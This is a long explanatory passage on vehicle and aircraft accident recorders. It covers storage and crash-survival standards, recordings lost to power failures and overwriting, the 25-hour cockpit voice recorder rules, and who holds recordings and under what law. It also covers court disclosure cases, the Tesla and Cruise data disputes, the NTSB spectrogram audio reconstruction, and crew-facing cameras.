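An older stream of 64 words a second would need under 9 MB. Sound takes more space. One uncompressed channel, sampled 16,000 times a second at 16 bits, fills 2.88 GB in 25 hours, and four channels fill about 11.5 GB. That would still fit on a cheap memory card, though memory that survives a crash and has a regulator's approval costs much more.

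Limited memory was a good reason for short recordings in the days of tape, but it no longer is. Recorders already on sale hold far more than the law requires. Aerospace Innovations' *The 25-Hour Retrofit*, a trade magazine's discussion with two manufacturers, describes one with room for 1,600 hours of flight data and 45 hours of crew conversation. These are manufacturers' figures, but they are plausible because 1,600 hours at the fast rate above comes to less than 9 GB. The FAA found that a new 25-hour voice recorder costs at most about $5,209 more than a two-hour one, and sometimes almost nothing more.

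### Putting events in order

Recordings are less useful if investigators can't tell the order of events. Airliners traditionally carry separate voice and data recorders, so investigators have to line up the two recordings. The data recorder stores each press of a pilot's radio switch, and investigators match these presses to the transmissions heard on the voice recorder. Matching several presses shows whether one recording runs slightly fast or slow relative to the other.

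A common clock matters more when control passes between a person and a machine. UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that can keep their lane and speed without the driver, requires a recorder for this purpose, called the Data Storage System for Automated Driving. It records events, rather than the stream of speeds and brake pressures that a crash recorder stores. It makes an entry each time the driver switches the automated system on or off, and each time the system asks the driver to take over or starts an emergency manoeuvre. It also logs severe failures and detected collisions. Each entry has a date, a time and, where one applies, a reason.

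The timestamps need only be accurate to one second, so a driver grabbing the wheel and an impact half a second later can have the same timestamp. The regulation therefore requires entries with the same timestamp to show the order in which they occurred. A reliable sequence matters more than a precise time for deciding whether the driver or the car was in control. To reconstruct the collision, an investigator would also need the car's crash recorder and some way to match the two records.

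### Crash, fire and water

Airliner recorders face the most demanding tests. The FAA's current approval requirements are based on an industry standard, ED-112A, which subjects the protected memory to a shock of 3,400 times the force of gravity for 6.5 milliseconds. That is equivalent to stopping from about 500 km/h in that time, assuming the usual half-sine pulse. A 227 kg weight with a steel pin about 6 mm across is dropped on the memory from three metres, and a press squeezes the memory with a force of 5,000 pounds for five minutes. The memory must also survive fire, 30 days in seawater and the pressure at a depth of 20,000 feet.

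| Recorder | How much it keeps | Fire test | Shock or crash test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight data recorder | 25 hours | 1,100 °C for 1 hour; 260 °C for 10 hours | 3,400 g for 6.5 ms |
| Cockpit voice recorder | 2 hours, moving to 25 | Same | Same |
| Ship voyage data recorder | 48 hours in protected capsules; 30 days inside the ship | 1,100 °C for 1 hour; 260 °C for 10 hours | 50 g for 11 ms |
| US locomotive recorder | 48 hours | 750 °C for 1 hour; 260 °C for 10 hours (one of two permitted sets of tests) | 55 g for 100 ms |
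| US car event data recorder | 5 seconds before a crash, rising to 20 | None | Data must survive standard crash tests |
| UN car event data recorder | 5 seconds before a crash | None | Data must survive standard crash tests |
| UN recorder for automated driving | A list of events, oldest overwritten first | None | Data must survive standard crash tests |

The two fire tests represent burning fuel, which produces an hour of intense heat, and wreckage or cargo, which can smoulder around a recorder all night. A ship's recorder must survive the same fires but a much weaker shock, equivalent to a stop from about 12 km/h, because ships seldom stop suddenly. A car's recorder has no fire test, so fire may destroy its data in a crash that leaves no one to describe what happened.

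A recorder that survives must also be easy to find. Modern electronics would fit in a much smaller box, but according to Aerospace Innovations there is a minimum size so that searchers can spot the recorder in wreckage. After Air France 447 fell into the Atlantic in 2009, French investigators asked for underwater beacons that transmit for 90 days instead of 30. On ships, newer voyage recorders have both a fixed capsule and one that floats free when the ship sinks.

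An aircraft could likewise eject a floating recorder, or send its data by satellite before it crashes. Curtiss-Wright, which sells the satellite version, told the magazine that a serious drawback of ejection is that the recorder must never eject by accident. It also conceded that investigators will always want the original recording. If the US regulator follows its advisory committee, it will not require either method of recovering flight data faster before the end of 2036.

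### When the power fails

On 29 December 2024, a Jeju Air Boeing 737-800 struck a flock of birds near Muan airport in South Korea. It landed with its wheels up, overran the runway and hit an embankment, killing 179 of the 181 people on board. Korean investigators said that both recorders had "simultaneously stopped" before the impact, according to FlightGlobal. The recordings end at 08:58:50 and the aircraft hit the embankment at 09:02:57, according to the preliminary report as cited by Good Morning America, so the last four minutes and seven seconds are missing.

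The Hong Kong outlet Sing Tao Headline's *济州航空空难* (2026) reports interim findings that a Korean member of parliament had obtained. The first officer called out birds at 08:58:11, and nine seconds later the crew announced that they were abandoning the landing. The recorder picked up the bird strike at 08:58:26. The surviving sound and data continue for 24 seconds after the strike, during which the crew declared severe damage and began shutting down an engine. Investigators have no recording of the crew deciding to land straight away, or of any attempt to lower the wheels.

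An early theory was that the aircraft had lost all electrical power. AVweb's *Last Four Minutes Of CVR, FDR Data Missing From Jeju Crash* supports this by noting that the aircraft stopped broadcasting its position at the same time. The interim finding that one engine ran until impact weakens the theory slightly, but a running engine does not guarantee that its generator is supplying power. The recorders needed a power source independent of the aircraft's supply, whatever caused that supply to fail.

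Canadian and American investigators had asked for that after Swissair 111. South Korea's version of the rule requires a backup that powers the voice recorder for 9 to 11 minutes, but only on aircraft introduced after 1 January 2018. According to The Korea Times (2025), the Jeju aircraft had entered service in the country in 2017 and reportedly had no backup. Such a backup would have kept the voice recorder running through the missing four minutes.

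A battery might not have solved the problem. An expert quoted in The Asia Business Daily's *Black box storage becomes difficult when both engines fail* said that because of this aircraft's design, a backup battery could not have supplied power after the cut unless the airline had also replaced other equipment. The Korean requirement also covers only the voice recorder. Backing up the data recorder is harder because the sensors and the unit that collects their readings need power as well. A satellite link would not have helped if it drew on the supply that had failed.

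A recorder with backup power can still lose data if its sensors have none, as happened on the container ship *Dali*. On 26 March 2024 the ship lost electrical power while leaving Baltimore and struck the Francis Scott Key Bridge, killing six members of a road crew. According to the timeline NTSB investigators gave at a press briefing the next day, alarms sounded on the ship's bridge at 01:24:59, and at about the same moment the voyage data recorder stopped receiving data from the ship's systems. It began receiving data again at about 01:26:02. In between, the microphones kept working on the reserve supply and recorded the steering orders.

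The recorder complied with the rules. The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, requires two hours of reserve power for bridge audio when the ship's main and emergency supplies fail, but not for the rest of the data. At about nine knots, the *Dali* travelled roughly its own length during those 63 seconds. Investigators could hear the orders given on the bridge, but they could not determine from the recorder how the rudder responded. To keep capturing this data through a blackout, a recorder needs a few essential sensors, such as those for the rudder, heading and engine, to be on the reserve supply too.

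In November 2025 the NTSB traced the blackout to a loose signal wire, which a badly placed label had kept from seating properly in its terminal. Investigators found the fault by examining the ship. A voyage data recorder with better power would still have missed it, because no such recorder has a parameter for a loose wire.

### Alaska Airlines 1282 and the 25-hour rule

A recording can also disappear when the power stays on. On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 as it climbed through about 14,830 feet after leaving Portland, Oregon. The crew returned and landed safely, with eight people slightly injured. NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) shows that Boeing had delivered the aircraft without the four bolts that should have held the plug in place.

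Investigators had an almost intact aircraft and a living crew, but no cockpit audio from the accident, because the recorder kept only two hours and nobody stopped it in time. The NTSB could still find the cause because it originated in a factory. The NTSB also found that the crew had trouble communicating while wearing oxygen masks, and it called for better training. The lost audio would have been the obvious evidence of how serious those problems were.

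The accident exposed two weaknesses, the recording's short duration and its lack of protection from overwriting. The NTSB considered Alaska's procedures for preserving the recording ineffective. It asked the FAA to require airlines to add preservation steps to their emergency procedures and checklists, for ground staff as well as crews. The FAA's *Data Preservation for Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR)* (2026), issued on 1 July, only recommends that company manuals include an instruction for staff to pull the recorder's circuit breaker after a reportable event.

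Pulling the circuit breaker to keep a recording from being overwritten is easy, but it is a weak safeguard. Somebody has to remember to do it after an emergency, and everyone who later works on the aircraft has to leave the breaker alone. It also gives control of the evidence to the people whose conduct the recording may show. A longer recording gives more people more time to act before the evidence is lost. The recorder overwrites old data only while it has power, so a 25-hour recording can last well over a day if the aircraft is switched off overnight.

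International rules moved first. ICAO adopted a 25-hour standard in 2016 for commercial aircraft over 27,000 kg built from January 2021, and Europe has a matching requirement. The NTSB recommended 25 hours for new American aircraft in 2018, after the San Francisco near miss. By January 2024 it could list at least 14 more investigations that overwritten recordings had hampered since then. Congress put a requirement into law that May, and the FAA published its own rule on 2 February 2026. The most recent official summary, the FAA's *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)* of August 2026, gives these dates:

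| US aircraft that must carry a voice recorder | When 25 hours becomes compulsory |
|---|---|
| Airliners, and airline-type aircraft with 30 or more seats, built on or after 16 May 2025 | Already in force |
| Other aircraft of 27,000 kg or more, with 29 or fewer seats | If built on or after 2 February 2027 |
| Other aircraft under 27,000 kg | If built on or after 2 February 2029 |
| Existing airliners and airline-type aircraft with 30 or more seats | By 16 May 2030 |

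In late 2026, an American airline can still legally fly an older aircraft with a two-hour recorder, and it can continue to do so until the 2030 deadline, more than three years away. The statute itself sets that deadline, so it doesn't depend on a further FAA rule. The deadline doesn't apply to existing business jets or smaller charter aircraft, many of which may keep their two-hour recorders until they are retired.

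The NTSB wanted the FAA's own rule to cover existing aircraft. The FAA refused, partly because Congress had already dealt with airliners and partly because of cost. It estimated that equipping 23,273 aircraft at $25,000 each would cost about $582 million, before any extra installation work. The NTSB counted only 13,500 aircraft, which would bring the total to about $338 million. FlightGlobal's *US FAA finalises 25h CVR mandate with later deadline for smaller aircraft* reports that the FAA attributes the difference to cargo aircraft and to passenger aircraft with six to nine seats, which the NTSB had left out. L3Harris, a recorder manufacturer that would clearly benefit from a larger market, counted 8,243.

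Installation is the less predictable part of the cost. L3Harris told the FAA that standard fittings make recorders easy to swap, but the FAA's advisory committee warned that some aircraft types would need expensive modification and that others might not be able to comply. The committee asked for exemptions and realistic deadlines. Pilots' unions objected to longer recordings because they capture more private conversation and hours of unrelated flying. The answer to that objection depends largely on who may listen, which is a matter for the law on custody and access.

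### Continuous and triggered recording

All the aircraft, ship and train recorders described so far run continuously and overwrite their oldest data. A car's event data recorder instead holds the last few seconds of data in a temporary buffer and discards them unless an event meets a set condition. Under the US rule, the usual condition is a change in speed of at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. The recorder then saves the buffer, along with data from the crash. If an airbag has gone off, it locks the record so that later events cannot replace it.

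Locking the data when an event triggers the recorder is an advantage. If the Alaska recorder had saved a protected copy of its audio when the cabin lost pressure, no one would have needed to pull a breaker to preserve it. Triggered recording also uses little memory and collects much less about a driver's everyday life than continuous recording does.

The weakness of a triggered recorder is that somebody has to define in advance what counts as an event. If a 1,500 kg car hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h and the two move off together, the car slows by only about 2.4 km/h. That is well below the threshold, so a fatal collision may leave no record unless the driver brakes very hard or something else sets off the trigger. UN Regulation 160 partly closes this gap by adding a trigger for cars with devices that protect pedestrians, such as a bonnet that pops up on impact. A near miss changes the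 car's speed even less. The San Francisco approach would not have set off a crash trigger, since the Airbus touched nothing.

Lowering the trigger threshold captures more near misses but also more potholes and kerbs, which can fill a small memory with trivial events. A better design records continuously and locks a copy when a trigger fires or a person asks for one. The continuous recording covers events that nobody foresaw, and the locked copy is safe from overwriting if nobody reacts in time. A full day of detailed flight data takes up 138 MB, so a few locked copies would need very little storage.

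If no trigger fires, the data is saved only if someone reports the event, so the recorder should keep continuous data for longer than the usual delay between an event and its first report. The two hours kept in the Air Canada case were far too short. A ship's 30-day internal record leaves much more time for a report, but it has no protective capsule and may be lost with the ship.

### Making the data readable

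An undamaged recording may still be unintelligible. The flight data stream is a series of 12-bit numbers with no labels, so the number 2,048 might be an altitude in one position and a throttle angle in the next. An investigator needs the document that shows which parameter occupies each position and how to convert each number into units such as feet or degrees. The document has to match the modifications made to that particular aircraft. Without it, the investigator has to infer the layout or ask the manufacturer for help, as investigators did after the Lauda Air crash.

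The US car rule requires manufacturers to make a tool for reading the recorder commercially available, by licence or otherwise. The UN rule for automated driving requires access through a standard electronic interface, even when the car's main power supply is dead. Companies sell such tools for aircraft recorders. One handheld reader described in Aerospace Innovations works with nearly 50 types of recorder, and another manufacturer supplies software that lets a technician download data to an ordinary laptop without removing the recorder from the aircraft.

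A working microphone can still produce a recording in which nobody can make out the words. The advisory committee asked the FAA for guidance on pass/fail criteria for installers testing the audio quality of cockpit voice systems. With such criteria, an installer could catch an unintelligible channel on the ground.

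## Who should hold the recordings and who may open them

Investigators cannot use even a complete, readable recording if the company holding it has lost it or withholds it. A recording can also harm the people on it if it reaches the press or a disciplinary hearing. Custody involves the powers to delete a recording, delay its release, read it and publish it. The law often divides these powers among several parties.

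### Five possible custodians

Airlines, railways and shipping companies hold most recordings from day to day because they run the machines. An airline can read its own flight data at any time, and it can lose a cockpit voice recording by leaving the aircraft powered up. US rules require the operator to preserve recordings after a serious event until the NTSB takes them. Alaska Airlines failed to do this in 2024, and the FAA's response still leaves airlines responsible for preserving recordings.

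An operator wants to prevent the next accident, but the recording may also be the best evidence against it in court. The operator can also release too much data. In August 2013 a Super Puma helicopter crashed into the sea near Sumburgh, in Shetland, killing four passengers. Within a month the operator had sent flight data from the recorder to the police. According to the Scottish judge Lord Jones (2015), in *Frank Mulholland QC, The Lord Advocate*, the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) later told both the operator and the police that this had breached European law.

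Manufacturers increasingly hold data that vehicles send them over a mobile connection. Sometimes only the manufacturer can decode the data, and outsiders may not know that it has a copy. The manufacturer's engineers want the data to improve the product, while its lawyers may want to use the data to defend the product or keep the data from an opponent.

A public accident investigator can seize recordings from everyone else. Canada's Transportation Safety Board does so routinely, which frustrates shipowners who can't use their own recordings in later lawsuits, according to *On-board audio recordings* (2022), an article by the law firm BLG. An investigator has no damages to pay and little reason to delete anything. But it needs crews to talk openly after the next accident, so it tends to resist requests for recordings from courts and police. It may also take a year or more to report.

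A neutral third party can hold data that rivals would not give each other. US airlines share routine flight data through a programme called ASIAS. MITRE, a non-profit research company, stores and analyses the data. The airlines keep their originals, so MITRE cannot stop an airline from deleting them. Participation is voluntary, which gives MITRE a reason to publish only findings that contributors will accept.

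The last option is to leave the recording with the owner of the machine or the person recorded. A car owner can scrap the recorder along with the car, but usually lacks the tool to read it. Pilots have more control over the recording. The British government told Lord Jones's court that a crew can erase the voice recording very quickly after a flight, or disable the recorder in the air. People who fear blame have a reason to erase or prevent a recording, though it might equally clear them.

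The operator is the practical custodian during ordinary operations because it needs the data every day. After an accident, a public investigator is the safest of the five if others can ask a court for access, because it has the least to gain from any particular finding.

| Custodian | Delete | Delay | Read | Publish | Main incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Yes, often by doing nothing | Until an investigator or court steps in | Yes | Some data, within law and union agreements | Prevent accidents, limit liability |
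| Manufacturer | Its own copy, sometimes the vehicle's too | Yes, especially if nobody knows the data exists | Yes, sometimes alone | Selectively | Improve and defend the product |
| Public investigator | Possible, but little reason to | Months or years | Yes | Transcripts and analysis, rarely audio | Find causes, keep crews' trust |
| Neutral third party | Its own copy | As its agreements allow | Yes, usually without names | Pooled findings | Keep contributors and funding |
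| Owner or person recorded | Sometimes | By refusing consent | Often lacks the tools | Car owners can, crews usually can't | Privacy, avoiding blame |

### The legal layers

The international rule for aviation is in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that created ICAO. Paragraph 5.12, as Lord Jones quotes it, forbids a state to release cockpit voice recordings and certain other records for any purpose other than the investigation, unless the state's judicial authority decides that disclosure "outweighs the adverse domestic and international impact" on that investigation or any future one. ICAO has since revised the wording but kept the balancing test.

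According to a note to the paragraph, the rule exists because people may stop giving information to investigators if it ends up in disciplinary or criminal proceedings, and flight safety would suffer. A separate attachment adds that cockpit recorders may intrude on crews' privacy in a way that people in other professions don't experience.

Jurisdictions implement the test differently in their laws. European Regulation 996/2010 lets a court order disclosure for other lawful purposes, but only of data "strictly necessary" for them. Canada makes recordings privileged and lets a court or coroner lift the privilege if the public interest in the proper administration of justice outweighs it.

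US law can give the parties to a lawsuit more access to cockpit recordings than the public gets. Under 49 U.S.C. § 1114, the NTSB may not publish cockpit audio, but it must publish the parts of the transcript it considers relevant. Under § 1154, a court may let a litigant hear the recording if the judge first reviews it in private and concludes that the litigant can't get a fair trial with only the transcript. The court must then limit who else may hear it. FAA regulations also bar the agency from using a cockpit voice recording to fine a pilot or take action against a pilot's certificate.

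The ban on publication dates to the 1988 crash of Delta Air Lines Flight 1141, according to Michigan Public's *The NTSB tries to keep cockpit audio recordings private* (2026). Before take-off, the crew joked about flight attendants' dating habits and said they wanted it on the recorder in case they crashed. They then took off without properly setting the flaps and slats, and the plane crashed. The release of the audio embarrassed the pilots and the airline, and Congress passed the ban in response.

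Routine flight data is protected differently. When an airline has an approved flight data monitoring programme, which analyses recordings from ordinary flights, 14 C.F.R. § 13.401 stops the FAA from using that data to punish the airline or its staff, except for criminal or deliberate acts. Because the regulation binds only the FAA, airlines and pilots' unions usually sign agreements that restrict what managers may see. These agreements often allow only one person, the gatekeeper, to link a flight to a named pilot.

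For cars, the Driver Privacy Act of 2015 gives ownership of the data in an event data recorder to the vehicle's owner or, if it is leased, the lessee. Anyone else needs consent, a court's authorisation or one of a few other grounds:

- a federal safety investigation, with the owner's identity protected
- emergency medical care after a crash
- traffic safety research that doesn't disclose who the owner is

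The Act covers data kept in the recorder, but it does not clearly cover a copy that the car has already sent to its manufacturer. An owner can also consent by signing up to a subscription service whose terms describe the data collection, though few people read such terms closely. The Act gives no rights to a pedestrian whom the car hits.

### Voices rebuilt from a picture

In May 2026, members of the public got around the ban on releasing cockpit audio by using a document the NTSB had published. UPS Flight 2976, a cargo aircraft, had crashed on take-off from Louisville, Kentucky, in November 2025 after an engine separated from the wing. The crash killed three crew and 12 people on the ground. The voice recorder had picked up a high-pitched ringing that began just after the nose lifted, and investigators couldn't identify it.

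The NTSB opened its docket, the public file of evidence, for a public hearing on 19 and 20 May. The docket included a transcript and a PDF with spectrograms of the recording. A spectrogram shows time along one axis and frequency along the other, and uses brightness or colour to show the strength of the sound at each point.

Someone with a spectrogram can turn it back into sound by reading the strength of each frequency off the image and adding the tones together. The image usually doesn't show phase, the point in its cycle that each tone has reached at a given moment, so software has to estimate it. Engineers have had methods for doing this since the 1980s, but errors in the estimate can make the result sound hollow or distorted.

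Scott Manley, an engineer and YouTuber, posted that the NTSB might have released cockpit audio by accident. Michigan Public reports that John McElhone, who runs a small turbine company and says he knows nothing about audio, rebuilt the audio in about ten minutes with an AI coding tool. He kept his version offline, but others posted theirs. According to *A PDF let the internet hear the final words in the cockpit* (Skores, 2026), the clip covered the last 30 seconds of the flight and had background noise and echoes.

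The NTSB closed its entire docket system, which covered thousands of investigations. Ryan (2026), in *NTSB Temporarily Pulls Public Docket System*, quotes the agency as saying it needed to examine the scope of the problem. The agency also urged X and Reddit to remove the clips. The statute restricts publication by the Board but doesn't mention other people who work from a published image, which may be why the agency asked rather than ordered. By 30 May it had restored most dockets, including the UPS one, and was still reviewing 41.

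A spokesperson told Skores that nobody had known audio could be recreated from a picture. That may have been true inside the agency, but audio engineers knew. McElhone said that the AI had used existing tools and that a person could have written the code by hand, more slowly. AI mattered because it let people without the skill use the method. Investigators therefore can't assume a redaction is secure just because an ordinary reader couldn't have recovered the missing material last year.

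The agency's chair, Jennifer Homendy, defended the ban as protecting privacy, investigations and grieving families. Manley accepted that the NTSB should never have published the images, but thought the pilots sounded calmer and more professional in the audio than they had seemed in the transcript. Closing the dockets also kept outside experts from using them to check the NTSB's work, and the source of the ringing was still unknown at the end of May. A narrower fix would be to publish only the frequencies under discussion, leaving out the range of human speech where possible, and to have someone try to reconstruct the voices before each release.

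### Courts that opened the recorder

Courts have been more willing than investigators to let people hear recordings, though generally only people involved in a case. The leading Canadian ruling concerns an Air Canada flight that struck the ground short of the runway at Halifax in March 2015, sending 25 of the 138 people on board to hospital. Passengers sued the airline, the manufacturer Airbus, the airport and others, and Airbus asked for the cockpit recording as part of its defence. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's plain-language summary, the Transportation Safety Board held the only copy and refused to release it, and the airline and its pilots supported the refusal.

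In *Canada (Transportation Safety Board) v. Carroll‑Byrne* (2022), the Supreme Court of Canada voted seven to two to uphold a judge's order releasing a cockpit recording. The judge had first listened to it in private. The majority weighed the recording's relevance, its value as proof and the need for it against pilots' privacy and aviation safety, which depends on crews speaking freely. Confidentiality is the default, and the party asking for the recording has to show that it can't get the evidence elsewhere, for instance by using the Board's report to refresh the pilots' memories. Here, the pilots' testimony had gaps on points central to the cause of the accident. The recording was released only to the parties and under conditions, according to WeirFoulds' *Transportation Notes*.

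The two dissenting judges agreed with much of this test but would have sent the request to a different judge. They objected that the first judge had ordered release because the recording would make the evidence more complete, and had given weight to the aims of class actions, which they considered irrelevant. The first objection is reasonable, because audio nearly always makes the evidence more complete, and the privilege would protect very little if that were enough to justify release.

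In the Sumburgh case, the Lord Advocate, who heads Scotland's prosecution service, was investigating the four deaths and requested the helicopter's combined recorder, which held 78 hours of flight data and two hours of audio. Investigators had found no technical fault that could have caused the crash, so the police wanted an expert's view of how the crew had flown. The AAIB would not release the recording without a court order, which the pilots and their union, BALPA, opposed.

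The British government warned that if courts routinely ordered disclosure, pilots would sometimes be tempted to disable the recorder and might get into the habit of erasing it after incidents. Robert Bishton of the Civil Aviation Authority, the UK regulator, replied that he knew of no research or other evidence that they would. Neither side was neutral, since the government was defending its investigators and the police had asked Bishton's department for the expert opinion. Lord Jones also noted that Annex 13 recommends a non-punitive system for voluntary incident reports but makes no such recommendation for accident investigations.

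The judge ordered the release. According to Counsel's *Lord Advocate petitioner*, he held that the police strictly needed the data and that the benefits of disclosure outweighed the harm to the AAIB's current and future investigations. Scottish Legal News' *Judge grants order for disclosure of flight data recorder* reports that he also said investigators could not be made to hand over cockpit recordings routinely and that his decision set "no precedent". BALPA appealed the following month, according to The Shetland Times' *Balpa appeals decision to release black box data*.

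The AAIB had not finished its investigation when Lord Jones ruled, which makes his order bolder than the Canadian one. In an American case described by the law firm Holland & Knight (2010), the court reasoned that releasing the audio could do little damage to the NTSB's investigation because it was already finished. The judge called the voice recorder "often the only piece of neutral evidence in an air crash case" and used a protective order to limit who could hear the audio.

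### Courts divided over reports

The same conflict is sharper for confidential reports because people can choose not to write them, whereas crews must carry a recorder. Fear of a lawsuit could therefore stop a report from being written at all. US courts have disagreed about how much weight to give this risk when litigants ask for reports made under ASAP, the airlines' reporting programme.

The first ruling followed the crash of American Airlines Flight 965 near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995, which killed 159 people. The airline withheld 23 ASAP documents from the victims' lawyers. Judge Marcus (1997, *In Re Air Crash Near Cali, Colombia on December 20, 1995*) weighed whether disclosure would discourage frank reports, the public interest in safe flying, how much useful evidence the court would gain, and whether other courts or legislatures had recognised a privilege to withhold such reports.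 No court or legislature had done so, but he found a real risk that pilots would stop reporting. He also found little to gain from disclosure, since most of these reports would never exist without the promise of confidentiality.

The privilege Marcus created was qualified, so the lawyers could overcome it by showing a specific need and proving they couldn't get the information elsewhere. He saw that they might succeed, because if pilots had reported hazards around Cali before the crash, the reports could show that American knew about them. He ordered American to give him all 23 documents so he could read them privately if the lawyers made their case.

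A Kentucky court took the opposite view after a Comair flight crashed at Lexington in August 2006. Comair argued that ASAP would "wither and die" without a privilege. The court replied that Comair should take this argument to Congress or the FAA, according to Holland & Knight's *Court Holds Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) Materials Not Protected by Privilege* (2008). The court found that the statute protecting voluntary reports was meant to keep them from the general public, and that giving them to the victims' lawyers under a confidentiality order didn't breach it. FAA regulations issued after the Cali ruling also expressly allowed disclosure by court order.

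In Claims Journal's *Aviation Officials Say Kentucky Ruling Could Jeopardize Safety Reporting* (2008), Prater, speaking for pilots' representatives, warned that the ruling could destroy the programme nationwide. Judge Forester was unmoved by Comair's warnings, which he compared to "cymbals banging together very loudly".

The Lexington view has since gained support. A Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo in 2009, killing 50 people. In *Neill v. Colgan Air, Inc. et al*, Judge Skretny (2013) ordered the airline to produce its ASAP reports and noted that federal courts had not followed Cali. He reasoned that Congress could have created a privilege for ASAP reports, as it had protected cockpit recordings, but had not done so even after considering the risk to reporting.

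That is a fair reading of the statutes, but Congress oddly gave more protection in court to recordings, which crews can't refuse to make, than to reports, which crews can choose not to file. If preventing silence is the main purpose, it would make more sense to give reports the stronger protection.

The collapse that airlines predicted has not happened. ASAP was still receiving thousands of reports in 2025, 17 years after Lexington. The rulings may still have done harm, because pilots may have kept reporting but left out whatever a lawyer could use, and the number of reports would not show that. An organisation that runs a reporting channel should at least avoid promising more confidentiality than the law does. It can truthfully tell staff that it will keep their names from managers and the public, but it should also tell them that a court may order it to hand over their reports.

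### When the manufacturer holds the evidence

Unlike in these aviation cases, not everyone in *Benavides v. Tesla* knew that the recording existed and who had it. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in the Florida Keys using its Autopilot driver-assistance system. He bent down to look for his phone, and the car ran a stop sign and a red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, according to *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* by the Chinese outlet 快科技 (2026), which relays a report by the electric-vehicle news site Electrek.

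The dispute about data concerned a file that the car had assembled around the moment of impact. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that the car sent this "collision snapshot" to Tesla's servers within minutes, after which the car's own copy was no longer readily accessible. When the victims' side asked for the data, Tesla said it did not have it. The victims' expert later recovered traces of the file from the car's Autopilot computer, and Tesla then found its own copy. Tesla blamed a mistake and denied hiding the data. Its lawyer told the court that the company had believed it did not have the file, and that the contents helped its case.

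Even if Tesla's explanation is true, the case shows a serious weakness in manufacturer custody. The victims' lawyers could not challenge the company's answer until they had found independent traces of the file. The Driver Privacy Act gave them little help because McGee owned the car. As a simple safeguard, the vehicle could keep a receipt listing each file it uploads, with the time and a checksum (a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters them). The owner, an investigator or a court could then ask for that exact file.

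In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal crash and awarded about $43 million in compensation plus $200 million in punitive damages against the company. The jury ruled on claims about the car's design and Tesla's warnings, not on whether Tesla had concealed evidence. Tesla has appealed, arguing that the driver's recklessness caused the crash and not any defect in the car (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The victims' side replies that Tesla misled the driver about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have backed Tesla, asking the court to overturn the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation. Tesla filed its latest brief in November 2026.

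Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, had a recording of a crash from the start but failed to tell regulators plainly what it showed. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise's early public statements described the first collision and the stop but not the dragging, which its first written reports to the federal road-safety regulator also left out.

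Cruise said it had shown regulators the full video the next day, but California's motor vehicle department said it had not seen the dragging at its meeting with the company. Staff did not point out the dragging. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate found that they had intended to let the video "speak for itself", and that a poor internet connection had disrupted some of the video calls. The firm blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and did not find that employees had intended to mislead them. The department received its own copy of the video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits 11 days later.

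In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay the federal regulator $1.5 million. In a later settlement with prosecutors, it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business that December.

Regulators could have avoided much of this by requiring the company to hand over the raw file within a day or so, instead of letting the company play the footage for them. Viewers can easily miss a few seconds of footage on a bad connection when the presenter doesn't mention them. A regulator with its own copy can replay the footage and compare it with the written report.

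### Cameras facing the crew

Train and truck crews have less protection than pilots from being watched by their employers. The American argument over railway cameras grew after a commuter train passed a red signal at Chatsworth, California, in 2008 and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The engineer had been sending text messages. The NTSB asked for cameras and microphones in locomotive cabs, and it wanted railways to go well beyond accident investigation by regularly reviewing the recordings to check that crews were following the rules.

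Congress largely agreed. The law behind the 2023 rule on passenger locomotives, 49 U.S.C. § 20168, lets railways use the images to verify that crews obey safety laws and company procedures, to investigate accidents and to document crimes. It forbids using them to retaliate against an employee. A railway may therefore discipline an engineer filmed texting, but it may not search the footage for an excuse to punish one who has complained about safety. In practice, legitimate discipline and retaliation can be hard to tell apart, since almost anyone will break some minor rule if a manager watches for long enough. The federal rule does not require cameras on freight trains, but large freight railways have installed them anyway.

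Rail unions object that constant filming invades privacy and gives managers a disciplinary tool, and some argue that the anxiety it causes could distract crews. The British research that the FAA's committee cited against cockpit cameras gives some support to the argument about distraction. Supporters of filming answer that a train's event recorder can show that the brakes came on late but not that the engineer was looking at a phone.

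In trucking, no federal rule requires driver-facing cameras, so company policy, union contracts and state privacy law settle most disputes. Fleet managers value the footage partly because it can clear a driver who has been wrongly blamed. But in a 2023 survey by the American Transportation Research Institute, a trucking industry body, drivers who already had the cameras rated them little more than two out of ten.

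Some evidence suggests that the cameras reduce risky driving when managers use them for coaching. Hickman and Hanowski, researchers at Virginia Tech, studied two trucking companies in 2010 whose cameras saved short clips when a truck braked or swerved hard. Once managers began reviewing the clips with drivers, recorded safety events fell by more than a third at one company and by about half at the other. The study had no separate control group and measured risky events, not crashes, so part of the drop may reflect drivers learning to avoid setting off the camera. It also tested coaching, so it provides little evidence on whether punishment would work as well.

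An employer could keep most of that benefit without giving managers free access to the footage. The camera would save clips only after a trigger or a report, and someone outside the driver's chain of command would review them. Honest errors would lead to coaching. The employer would discipline drivers only for a short list of acts agreed with the union beforehand, such as using a phone while the vehicle is moving or covering the lens. The driver would see the clip before any hearing.

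## How to combine reports with recorded data

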